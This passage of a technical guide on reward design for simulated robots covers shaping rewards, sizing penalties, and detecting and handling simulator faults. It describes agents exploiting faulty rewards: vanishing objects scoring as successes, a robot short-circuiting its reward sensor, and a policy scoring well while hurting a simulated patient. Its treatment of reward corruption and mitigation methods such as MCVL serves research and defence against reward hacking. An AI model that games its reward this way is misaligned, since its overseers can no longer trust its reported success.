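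The two signals help only if the training algorithm treats them differently. In the training code described in NVIDIA's *Algorithms*, this takes one line:

`rewards += gamma * values * time_outs`

For each robot that has run out of time, the program adds the discounted value estimate to the last reward. For the others, `time_outs` is zero, so the reward doesn't change. The special handling of good and bad endings skips robots that have timed out. A robot that falls on the same step that its time runs out therefore seems to escape the penalty, but it can't plan for this unless it observes the time.

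A programmer can also make the opposite mistake by labeling a fall as a timeout. The robot that earns 1 point per step then gets the same target, up to 100, for falling as for staying up, so it has no reason to keep its balance. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping for every early ending that the task itself didn't cause, which would include an episode cut off because the simulation broke down. The program therefore has to record why each episode ended as well as when.

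## How to write a reward for a simulated robot

A designer can avoid many of the faults described so far by writing the wanted outcome first, then the variables that measure it, then any guidance for learning, and finally the penalties. But a careful reward won't repair a faulty simulator. Reward design assumes that the modelled environment conforms to the real dynamics, according to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), and every false event breaks that assumption.

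### The outcome before the formula

Suppose a robot arm has to put a can in a basket. Before choosing any variables, the designer can describe the desired result in a sentence: when the episode ends, the can lies still inside the basket, the basket stands upright where it was, and nothing else in the kitchen has moved or broken. A designer who starts with a formula, such as minus the distance from can to basket, easily forgets to require that the basket stay in place and the rest of the kitchen stay undisturbed.

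In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies and developed eight checks for reward functions. One check follows the standard textbook advice to reward outcomes rather than a particular way of achieving them. The rewards in at least 13 of the papers went against this advice, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Two other checks are for outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice, such as repair costs that are also part of a collision penalty.

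Sometimes the goal includes how the robot moves, as with the humanoid that moved along on its hips once nothing required it to stand. Such requirements are harder to define precisely. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write rewards, two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the policy had done the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally.

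### What each term reads

The designer can then list the variables behind each term of the reward, and decide what the term returns if an object is missing. For the can, the list might look like this:

| Term | Variables | If the can is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can in basket | Positions and speeds of can and basket | Report an error, and don't count a success |
| Progress | Distance from can to basket | Report an error, never 0 |
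| Squeezing | Forces between fingers and can | Report an error, since 0 would mean a gentle grip |
| Disturbance | Positions of all other objects | Compute as usual, after checking that they are all present |

Zero is a dangerous default for a missing number because it is often the best possible value, as it is for a distance or a squeezing force. Many programs use NaN ("not a number") instead, but any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. If the code counts the can as fallen when its height is below 0.2 m, a can with a height of NaN counts as not fallen. It is better to count the can as safe only when its height is at least 0.2 m, because missing data then can't produce a success.

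The designer could also return the worst possible score for a missing object, but this would punish the robot when the simulator itself lost the object. Returning an error flag instead leaves the treatment of missing objects to the code that handles spoiled episodes.

The same list can include how often the program reads each variable and whether the robot can sense the event. This shows which penalties miss short impacts and which apply to contacts on a part without a sensor. But it doesn't reveal a variable that is present but wrong, such as Ant's contact forces, which were all zero for years.

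### Rewards for the outcome alone

A *sparse* reward gives points only for the outcome, for example 1 point if the can is in the basket at the end. A *dense* reward also gives points for steps along the way, such as approaching the can, gripping it and lifting it. The sparse reward depends on fewer variables, so fewer faults can affect it, and it gives no points for hovering over the basket.

An untrained robot may never earn a reward that is given only for success. Large simulations reduce this problem a little. With 16,384 parallel environments, a success that happens once in a million episodes will occur about once every 61 rounds of episodes, but one success among a million failures gives the training algorithm little to learn from.

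In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On an 8 × 8 grid, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with only the sparse reward and in 97.6% with a dense reward that a language model had written and revised. On a 5 × 5 grid, agents with only the sparse reward succeeded in 99.8% of episodes, and dense rewards from a language model's first attempt lowered this to 85.3% on average. In a third task, getting past lava, a hand-written dense reward did about as well as the sparse one (63.1% and 64.4%).

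The 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 versions have the same steps, so the difference probably comes from how often an untrained agent finishes by luck. When that is rare, the agent can learn from demonstrations first. Li and colleagues' bowl-stacking policy had done this and already succeeded fairly often, so a reward of 1 or 0 was enough to improve it. A designer can therefore try the sparse reward first and add guidance only if the robot almost never succeeds.

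### Potential-based shaping

Guidance rewards are risky because a robot may be able to collect them repeatedly. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the goal. At each step, the program adds

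$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. The bicycle gains points for approaching the goal and loses them again when it rides away. Without discounting, a full circle earns exactly zero.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted guidance over an episode of three steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_3$:

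$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, however long the episode is. If the program also sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the episode started. In the notation of the first section, the guidance is an error with the same $D$ for every policy, so it can't change their ranking.

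Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Later extensions need care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for turning any reward into a potential-based one turned out to change the best policy.

### A deleted object under two rewards

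In this invented example, a fault deletes an object that lies 0.5 m from its target with 200 steps left in the episode, and the code then reads the object's distance as 0. The robot receives a dense reward of minus the distance at every step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The deletion raises that reward from $-0.5$ to 0 on each of the 200 remaining steps, so the robot gains 100 points in all.

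A potential of minus the distance rises only once, from −0.5 to 0, so the deletion gains 0.5 points. These are the totals for the last 200 steps, if an honest robot needs 50 steps to move the object steadily to its target:

| What happens | Minus distance per step | Potential, final value unchanged | Potential, final value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object stays where it is | −100 | 0 | +0.5 |
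| Robot moves object to target | About −12.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fault deletes object | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the first reward, the deletion is worth 12.5 points more than doing the task. In the last column, all three totals are equal. The robot that did nothing gets its 0.5 points at the end, when the program sets the potential to zero. Without these points, the guidance would favour some policies over others.

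The robot's choice now depends entirely on the task reward. If that reward is 10 points for ending with a distance below 2 cm, and the success check also treats the missing object's distance as 0, the robot gets all 10 points when the object is deleted. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this, but it leaves the designer only one success check to protect, instead of a distance that affects the score 200 times.

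When a time limit stops the episode only for the convenience of training, the last state keeps its potential, and the sum includes the critic's estimate of the remaining reward.

### Faulty potentials and slow learning

A wrong potential does limited damage for another reason. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, a learner guided by a potential makes the same updates as an unguided learner that starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. A potential that gives the wrong value to a state where the cup has vanished therefore acts as a bad initial estimate, which the learner can correct with experience.

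This makes it safer to use an unreliable judge to set the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model this way, and the model's errors don't change which policies are best. A judge that confuses two drawers could still slow training, but it would no longer make the wrong drawer worth opening.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Each agent saw only nearby squares, and ten agents trained under each condition. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made learning faster than the sparse reward did. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, made no clear difference.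 A simpler bonus rewarded every step towards the goal but gave no penalty for steps away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. Moving back and forth between two squares earned about 2 points in the long run, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Setting the final potential to zero also rewarded agents for stepping into lava, because lava ends the episode. An agent halfway to the goal received about 0.5 points for doing so, compared with at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. These rewards even out over a whole episode, but an agent early in training reacts to the immediate reward. With the straight-line potential, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training. In an easier grid without lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a small field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried adding a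 constant to the potential, which didn't help.

Their proof also covers policies that receive only part of the state, because the sum cancels along every path. A designer can therefore base a potential on terrain heights that a blind robot can't measure. This won't make the robot overcautious in the long run, whereas a penalty for hitting steps might.

### How large a penalty should be

A penalty should reflect the risk the designer would accept. Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of nine published reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

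A second comparison adds a successful trip. If $G$ is the return of each outcome, the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the probability $p$ of success satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points for a successful 10 km trip and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes halfway, it earns 5 points for progress and loses 20 for the crash, for a return of −15. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.6. At that rate, the car completes three trips for every two crashes, or crashes once per 20 km. Even though the crash penalty is twice the reward for a successful trip, driving has a higher expected return than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than 40% of its trips.

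By this measure, a policy could crash more often than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under any of the nine published reward functions. Even under the strictest, an acceptable policy could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate such a driver does. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A designer can run the calculation backwards to find the penalty. Say an arm earns 10 points for delivering a cup, even if it knocks over a bottle on the way, and nothing for staying still. If the designer would sooner have it stay still than knock over a bottle in more than a fraction $q$ of deliveries, the penalty $c$ has to satisfy

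$$10 - q\,c = 0, \qquad c = \frac{10}{q}$$

For one delivery in fifty, the penalty $c$ is 500 points. But by design, this penalty makes staying still the better choice for any robot that knocks over bottles more often than that, which includes every robot that has just started training. The example of placing and hovering showed how a robot can learn to stop attempting the task, and ejections by the solver make this happen sooner.

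A much smaller penalty may be enough to teach the robot to be careful. Suppose a careful route loses 0.5 points by taking longer but lowers the risk of a knock from 5% to 1%. The careful route is better once the penalty exceeds $0.5/0.04 = 12.5$ points. A robot early in training that hits the bottle in 60% of attempts keeps trying as long as the penalty is below $10/0.6 \approx 16.7$. Training could therefore start with a penalty of 15 and raise it to 500 as the robot improves. Knox and colleagues suggest this kind of schedule for collisions, fixing the true penalty from the start and treating the smaller one as temporary guidance. Evaluations should use 500 throughout.

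These calculations depend on the code detecting the event. If it detects only one knock in four, a penalty of 500 averages 125 per knock. They also depend on people saying which outcomes they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores reward functions by how well they match such preferences, and warns that the score can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

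### When a limit works better than a price

Sometimes a designer can say how often an event may happen but not how many points it should cost. A *constrained Markov decision process* takes the limit directly. Training looks for the policy with the highest return $J(\pi)$ among those that keep the average number of events per episode, $K(\pi)$, within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\pi) \le d$$

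A common way to solve this is to let the program adjust the penalty itself. After each round of training, it updates the penalty $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(K - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. With a budget of 0.02 knocks per episode, a robot that averages 0.30 and $\eta = 10$, the penalty rises by 2.8 points. It goes on rising until the robot meets the budget, and falls again if the robot becomes more careful than necessary.

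Designers can use a limit for harm that nobody wants to trade for speed, such as pressing too hard on a person's arm, and an ordinary penalty for things they do want to trade, such as energy against time. A limit on an average still allows a few very bad episodes among many good ones, so the designer may also need a separate limit on the highest force.

Hidden events affect limits differently from penalties. If the solver throws out 3% of correctly placed cans and the budget for drops is 2%, a robot that places cans normally can't stay within the budget. The penalty then keeps rising until the robot finds a placement that avoids the fault or stops placing cans. If the code doesn't register drops at all, the penalty stays at zero and the training log looks as if the robot has never broken the limit. A penalty that never stops rising, or never leaves zero, is therefore a reason to check the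 event detector.

Another method, *constraints as terminations*, uses the end of the episode as the penalty. When the robot exceeds a limit, the program either ends the episode with a probability $\delta$ that grows with the size of the violation, or multiplies the future reward by $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a good walker with an expected future reward of 100 points loses 5, while a beginner with an expected 4 points loses 0.2. The penalty grows with the robot's ability, much like the schedule for collisions, but nobody has to plan it. The method requires the expected future reward to be positive. If it is negative, the robot gains by breaking the limit, just as it gains by falling over.

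### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most people change the reward until the robot behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world within an hour.

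The grid has food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, which gives 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry. Even so, 97% of participants added guidance, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

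Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by asking how good each condition was in itself. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of conditions seems reasonable. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. The example of the deleted object involves the same mistake, since minus the distance is a reasonable score for one moment but a bad one to add up 200 times.

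Participants who worked by trial and error also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangement, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.07. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the plain sparse reward came first for two of the algorithms.

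This was one toy task, but a robot designer has even more to overfit to. Someone who raises the penalty for drops until cans stop leaving the basket may be tuning the reward to a contact solver. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for guidance that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when a robot's behaviour reveals that the designer described the wanted outcome badly. A new fault in the simulator fits neither case, so the designer should repair it rather than change the reward.

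### A written reward as evidence

In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 83% of the submitted rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this kind of failure. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the environments the designer had in mind.

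Their example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on land with dirt and grass only, so the reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will later drive straight through lava. The alternative is to work out which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to write this one. If $\tilde w$ are the weights that the designer wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and $w$ is a candidate for the true weights, then

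$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ counts how often the robot meets each feature in the training environment when it follows the written reward, $\beta$ expresses trust in the designer, and $Z(w)$ is a normalising factor. With no lava in training, the count for lava is zero. Two candidates that differ only in their weight for lava therefore fit the evidence equally well, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before. A planner that avoids risk then goes around it.

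In another test, two sensors whose readings had matched throughout training gave different readings for some squares. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one chose a target where the readings matched.

Like the lava, a missing cup is a situation the designer did not plan for. The designer chose minus the distance as the reward for scenes that contained a cup, so the formula is no evidence of how to score a scene without one. The full method would be difficult to use on a robot arm because it needs a set of candidate rewards and a planner that can work with uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in grid worlds. Another drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid harmless things. But a designer can apply the idea by hand, by writing down the conditions that the reward assumes (one cup, on or above the table, moving at less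 than 3 m/s) and distrusting any score obtained outside them.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks in advance for new environments where a written reward might fail, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or ones that looked difficult. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash.

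### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, language models have taken over part of this work. In Eureka, an early and influential system, a language model receives a description of the task and writes several reward functions. The program trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy scores best, and returns statistics about it to the model, which writes a revised set. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run on a button-pressing task in which the best of eight initial reward functions led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

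That study put 14 such methods into a common framework, BIRD, and compared six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately and found that only four clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback and keeping the policy from the point in training where it scored highest. They then built two methods from simple choices, and these ranked first and second overall.

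The scores didn't always reflect good behaviour. A policy trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On tasks with a humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies that the researchers wrote by hand to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

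Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the model's first attempts at reward code. In *reward flooding*, the agent can collect so many small bonuses that it needn't finish the task. In the other, the code uses a variable as if it meant something else. This can leave an event unreported, because a bonus or penalty that tests the wrong field may never apply. The researchers' program trains a policy briefly, checks for warning signs and has the model revise its code. On a task with a key and a corridor, this raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

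Much of the gain came from warning the model about common faults rather than from diagnosing its own. Wang and colleagues put the warnings in the first request and tested three models, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision then made no statistically clear difference on either of two tasks.

Neither study tested whether a language model would notice a planted simulator fault, but the way these systems choose rewards gives some idea. One of Wang and colleagues' warning signs is a high reward with a success rate below 20%. This would flag a reward that gives points for deleted objects, but only if the success check treats a deleted object as a failure. If the check counts it as a success, both numbers are high and the program stops revising. Eureka's method could make matters worse. If seven rewards lead to a genuine 60% success rate and an eighth leads to 90% because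 its policy makes objects vanish, the program keeps the eighth.

Judging from video does not reliably solve this problem. In the BIRD study, people's ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks with a patient, where contact force matters and is hard to see. A vision-language model also scored clips in which the camera didn't show the relevant part of the scene, and the researchers found this only by looking at the clips. They recommend giving the judge the quantities it needs, such as speed, and both of their methods include simulator states in its input. A judge given contact forces could have detected the pressure on the patient's arm, unless the simulator had reported that force as zero.

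## How to test a reward and treat corrupted episodes

Even a carefully written reward can depend on a contact force that the simulator never fills in, so its designer has to test it in the simulator where the robot will train. This is easiest before training, when there is no policy yet that could be causing a bad score.

### Scripted runs before training

To test a reward, a designer can write short scripts that move the robot in known ways and compare their scores. For the arm that puts a can in a basket, one script places the can correctly and another does nothing. Each of the other scripts makes one mistake that the reward should penalise, such as squeezing the can, tipping the basket over or hitting a bottle with the elbow. The correct placement should score highest, and each bad run should lose points through the reward term for that mistake.

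If the robot squeezes an object and receives no penalty, the squeeze is not being reported. Random actions were enough to show that the contact forces in Ant were always zero. Scripts can also reveal events that the robot can't sense, provided the program saves the observations. If runs with and without the elbow knock differ in reward but not in what the robot observes, no policy can learn to tell them apart. An object that moves by itself in the idle run is a sign of a false event.

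A script that does the task correctly needs to be run many times in varied scenes. If the solver throws out one correctly placed can in twenty, it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations could serve as this test if the benchmark didn't skip the scenes where they fail. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of LingBot-VA, the benchmark skipped 968 scenes while scoring 2,060 episodes. Many of those demonstrations may have failed for ordinary reasons, but skipping them without explanation can also hide evidence of a fault.

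*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes adapting a cube-lifting task from mjlab to a different robot arm. At first, a policy that chose random actions produced no visible motion because the program scaled the actions down too far. After Frizza fixed the scaling, the arm moved, but the policy only learned to hover near the cube. Frizza spent a long time adjusting the reward before finding that the gripper couldn't lift the cube properly even under manual control. Replacing the gripper's detailed collision mesh with a simple box and changing the friction settings made lifting possible. With less stiff motor control as well, the policy learned the task, and it learned best with the original reward. A scripted lift at the start would have shown that the reward wasn't the problem.

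Scripts only cover events that somebody has thought of, however. Nobody would have written one that pushes a hide-and-seek ramp through the arena wall.

### A separate record for each reward term

During training, the program should log each reward term separately and record how often it is nonzero. Ant's missing contact cost was too small to notice in the total score, but a plot of that term alone would have been a flat line at zero. Separate logs also show when a policy earns more and more points for being near the basket but no more for success.

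An extra reward term can also work as a temporary test. When Frizza's robot wouldn't grasp the cube, Frizza added a reward for closing the gripper near it. If a robot still doesn't do what the added term directly rewards, the cause may be in the actions or the physics.

These logs reveal unreported events when a term stays at zero or jumps suddenly. They are less useful when a wrong value looks plausible. For instance, a walking robot's imaginary landings produce the same small deductions as real short steps, and a can that was ejected looks like an ordinary drop.

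### Checks at every physics step

A monitor can test whether the simulated scene meets the conditions the reward depends on. After each physics step, it checks that every object still exists, has a finite position, is inside the room, moves at a speed plausible for this robot, and doesn't overlap deeply with anything. Checking only once per policy step could miss the cause of an ejection, because the false overlap may last only 4 ms.

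A plain speed limit produces many false alarms because a dropped bottle also moves fast. Zhou and colleagues found that SimuGuard's free-fall comparison removed all 20 mistaken flags on a task in which the robot throws bottles away. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, the comparison raised the number of episodes that matched human raters' judgments from 39 to 58. The depth of the overlap also helps separate real artifacts from false alarms. On RoboDojo, only 8 of 62 flags with overlaps shallower than 3 mm were real, compared with 24 of 38 flags of the two deeper kinds. Keeping only the deeper kinds would have raised precision from 30% to 65% but missed 29% of the real artifacts.

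Recording everything can slow the simulation. In SAPIEN, the simulator behind RoboTwin, SimuGuard added 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each physics step. It lengthened runs by 23% on LIBERO and by 3 to 7% in Isaac Sim. For a training run with thousands of robots, a sensible compromise is to check simple limits in every environment and keep full recordings in only a few.

The program should save each flag and the moments before it. Frizza's training runs sometimes crashed on invalid numbers, and a guard saved the preceding 100 time steps. Some recordings showed the robot's parts passing into each other. Others showed the gripper squeezing the block against the robot's base until the block shot out. Frizza had earlier made the contacts very stiff, and could return them to their default once the simpler gripper worked.

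Recording how close each episode came to a limit also helps. Wan and colleagues explain that rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, can return this margin instead of just a pass or fail. With a speed limit of 3 m/s, a can that peaks at 2.9 m/s passes with a margin of 0.1 m/s. If the margin shrinks steadily during training, the policy may be approaching a fault.

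Such monitors detect violent false events and missing objects. They don't detect false events at ordinary speeds, like the drill that hung from an open gripper, or unreported events like those in Ant, where the motion was normal.

### A success measure outside the reward

A policy can learn to satisfy a faulty success check, so its evaluation should use a measure it doesn't train on. If the reward depends on the distance from the can to the basket, the separate measure could test whether the can stays on the basket's floor for a second after the gripper withdraws.

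*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested a success check on two tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Scripted controllers passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg, and random changes to the objects' positions, angles and friction made some attempts fail. The check used only the robot's measurements of its own body, as a check on a real robot might, and its results were compared with the true outcome, taken from the object's position in the simulator. Among the failures that the check wrongly counted as successes, a separate detector could identify nearly all the failed cube transfers from the body measurements, but it needed camera images to identify the failed peg insertions, so the right measure to add to a success check depends on the task.

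This kind of test catches unreported events and flaws in the success check, but it fails if both measures share an error. For example, when the solver throws a can out of the basket, every measure based on the can's position will count this as the robot's failure. A measure also loses its independence if engineers use it to choose among hundreds of policies, because they will then tend to choose policies that benefit from its errors.

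### A second engine and changed settings

A designer can check for events that depend on one engine by running the finished policy in another engine or with different solver settings. The settings can matter more than the choice of engine. When Zhou and colleagues started a simulation with a can sunk 20 mm into the basket's floor, Bullet, a third physics engine, pushed the can out at 1.02 m/s and MuJoCo at 1.05 m/s. With stronger error correction, Bullet pushed it out at 10.22 m/s.

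Success rates also vary between runs in the same engine. LingBot-VA succeeded at the can task 23, 24 and 20 times in three runs of 30 episodes each. In 15 of the 37 scenes, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A designer needs about 250 episodes in each engine to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the true success rate from 85% to 75%.

Replaying the recorded motor commands with one setting changed removes much of this noise, but a changed outcome alone doesn't identify the cause. The designer also has to check that the false event has disappeared. On the can task, capping the separation speed from just before the ejection until the end of the episode turned 18 of 21 failures with an artifact into successes. Making the can ten times heavier did the same for 14, and using more solver iterations did so for 12. But with more iterations the can still reached a median peak speed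 of 11.2 m/s, so the false event was still there.

Testing the policy in a second physics engine won't reveal a fault that both engines share, such as a collision shape that fills in the hole of a ring. It also won't reveal that the reward code ignores elbow contacts if both engines use the same code. A lower score in the second engine doesn't prove that the policy exploited a fault, since the policy may have adapted to the first engine's friction.

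### Five ways to treat a flagged episode

When a monitor flags an episode during training, the program can discard the episode, terminate it, or keep it and penalise the outcome. It can also truncate the episode and add the critic's estimate of the remaining reward. Alternatively, the designer can stop training and repair the simulator.

Two invented cases show how the choice affects what a robot learns. The robot earns 1 point if a can is in the basket at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise.

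In the first case, a robot can throw the can, which works half the time, or place it carefully, which works 90% of the time. The physics is correct, but the monitor flags every missed throw because the can exceeds the speed limit as it hits the floor. In the second case, the robot can place the can near the basket's wall or far from it. The solver ejects one in three cans that the robot correctly places near the wall, and the monitor flags exactly those.

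| Method | True success, or after repair | Penalise or terminate | Truncate and add estimate | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the can | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Places it carefully | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Places it near the wall | 90% | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Places it far from the wall | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Discarding makes throwing look perfect because only the successful throws remain, so training prefers it to careful placing. Truncation can have the same effect. If the critic can't tell in mid-air which throws will miss, its estimate $V$ for a throw has to satisfy

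$$V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,V$$

which gives $V = 1$. The missed throws receive the critic's estimate instead of their real outcome, and that estimate comes only from the successful ones.

Penalising is right for the throws, but for the ejections it teaches the robot to avoid the better placement. Truncation works well for ejections if the program uses the critic's estimate from just before the ejection, when the can was lying in the basket. Discarding also ranks the two placements correctly, although it slightly understates the value of the better one.

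Termination gives the same scores as a penalty here because the only reward comes at the end. With a negative reward at every step, the robot could gain by triggering the monitor to end the episode early, just as it can gain by falling. Termination is better suited to states the robot can and should avoid. Frizza ended episodes whenever the robot's parts passed into each other. This helped a lot, but some crashes continued until the contacts were softer.

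The right treatment therefore depends on whether the flags are correct and on what would have happened without the event. A simple safeguard is to score each method twice, once counting all its flagged episodes as failures and once counting them as successes. Throwing's success rate could then be anywhere from 50% to 100%. That range is too wide to rank throwing above careful placing, at 90%, so somebody should watch the flagged clips. Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish how many episodes had an artifact next to each success rate.

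Repair is the only treatment that gives the true rate in all four rows, but someone must first find the cause. Changing one constant in PhysX reduced the number of scripted demonstrations with an artifact from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a task with three bowls. Until a repair is available, it is reasonable to truncate episodes with verified ejections and to score flagged episodes as usual if nobody has checked them.

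### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

These treatments all depend on some way of recognising corrupted episodes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn without one. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

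where the corruption function $C_s$ may distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The model takes the motion as given, so it describes unreported events better than ejected cans.

If nothing limits the corruption, no agent can reliably do well. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment. They prove that in this case every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

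The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function turns it back before the agent receives it. The agent gets the same observations in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two add up to exactly 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other. The robot that gets a high reward in the shower and a low one for baking cakes can't tell which of the two rewards is corrupted.

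Limiting the number of corrupted states doesn't ensure that an agent will avoid them. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupted, the agent can go anywhere, and most states have a fairly high reward. Even an agent that accounts for possible corruption can settle permanently in a corrupted state, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupted. With 100 states that might be corrupted, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step.

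Independent information solves this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupted reward in the shower against. It would have a check if it could also learn about the shower elsewhere, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if, for every state, it has either one source of information known to be sound or more than $2q$ sources of which at most $q$ are corrupted. If at most one source is wrong, three are enough, because at least two will give the true reward.

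For a robot arm, the sources might be the coded success check, a person watching from two camera angles, and a second simulator. The sources have to fail independently, so three checks that read the same contact array count as one source.

Without extra sources of information about the reward, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. *Quantilisation* means choosing at random among the states whose reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the highest. If one state in a thousand is corrupted, the agent loses at most about 0.06 points per step in the simple model, where it can stay in any state it likes. A walking robot can't stay in any state it likes, and Everitt and colleagues describe their more general version as unsuitable for practical use.

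### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried to filter out corrupted experiences automatically. Their method, MCVL, is for algorithms that learn from a buffer of stored experience. It begins with experience that contains no exploits and trains a reward model and a value function on it. Each new experience then goes through these steps:

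1. The program compares the reward with the model's prediction and accepts the experience if they are close.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and value function.
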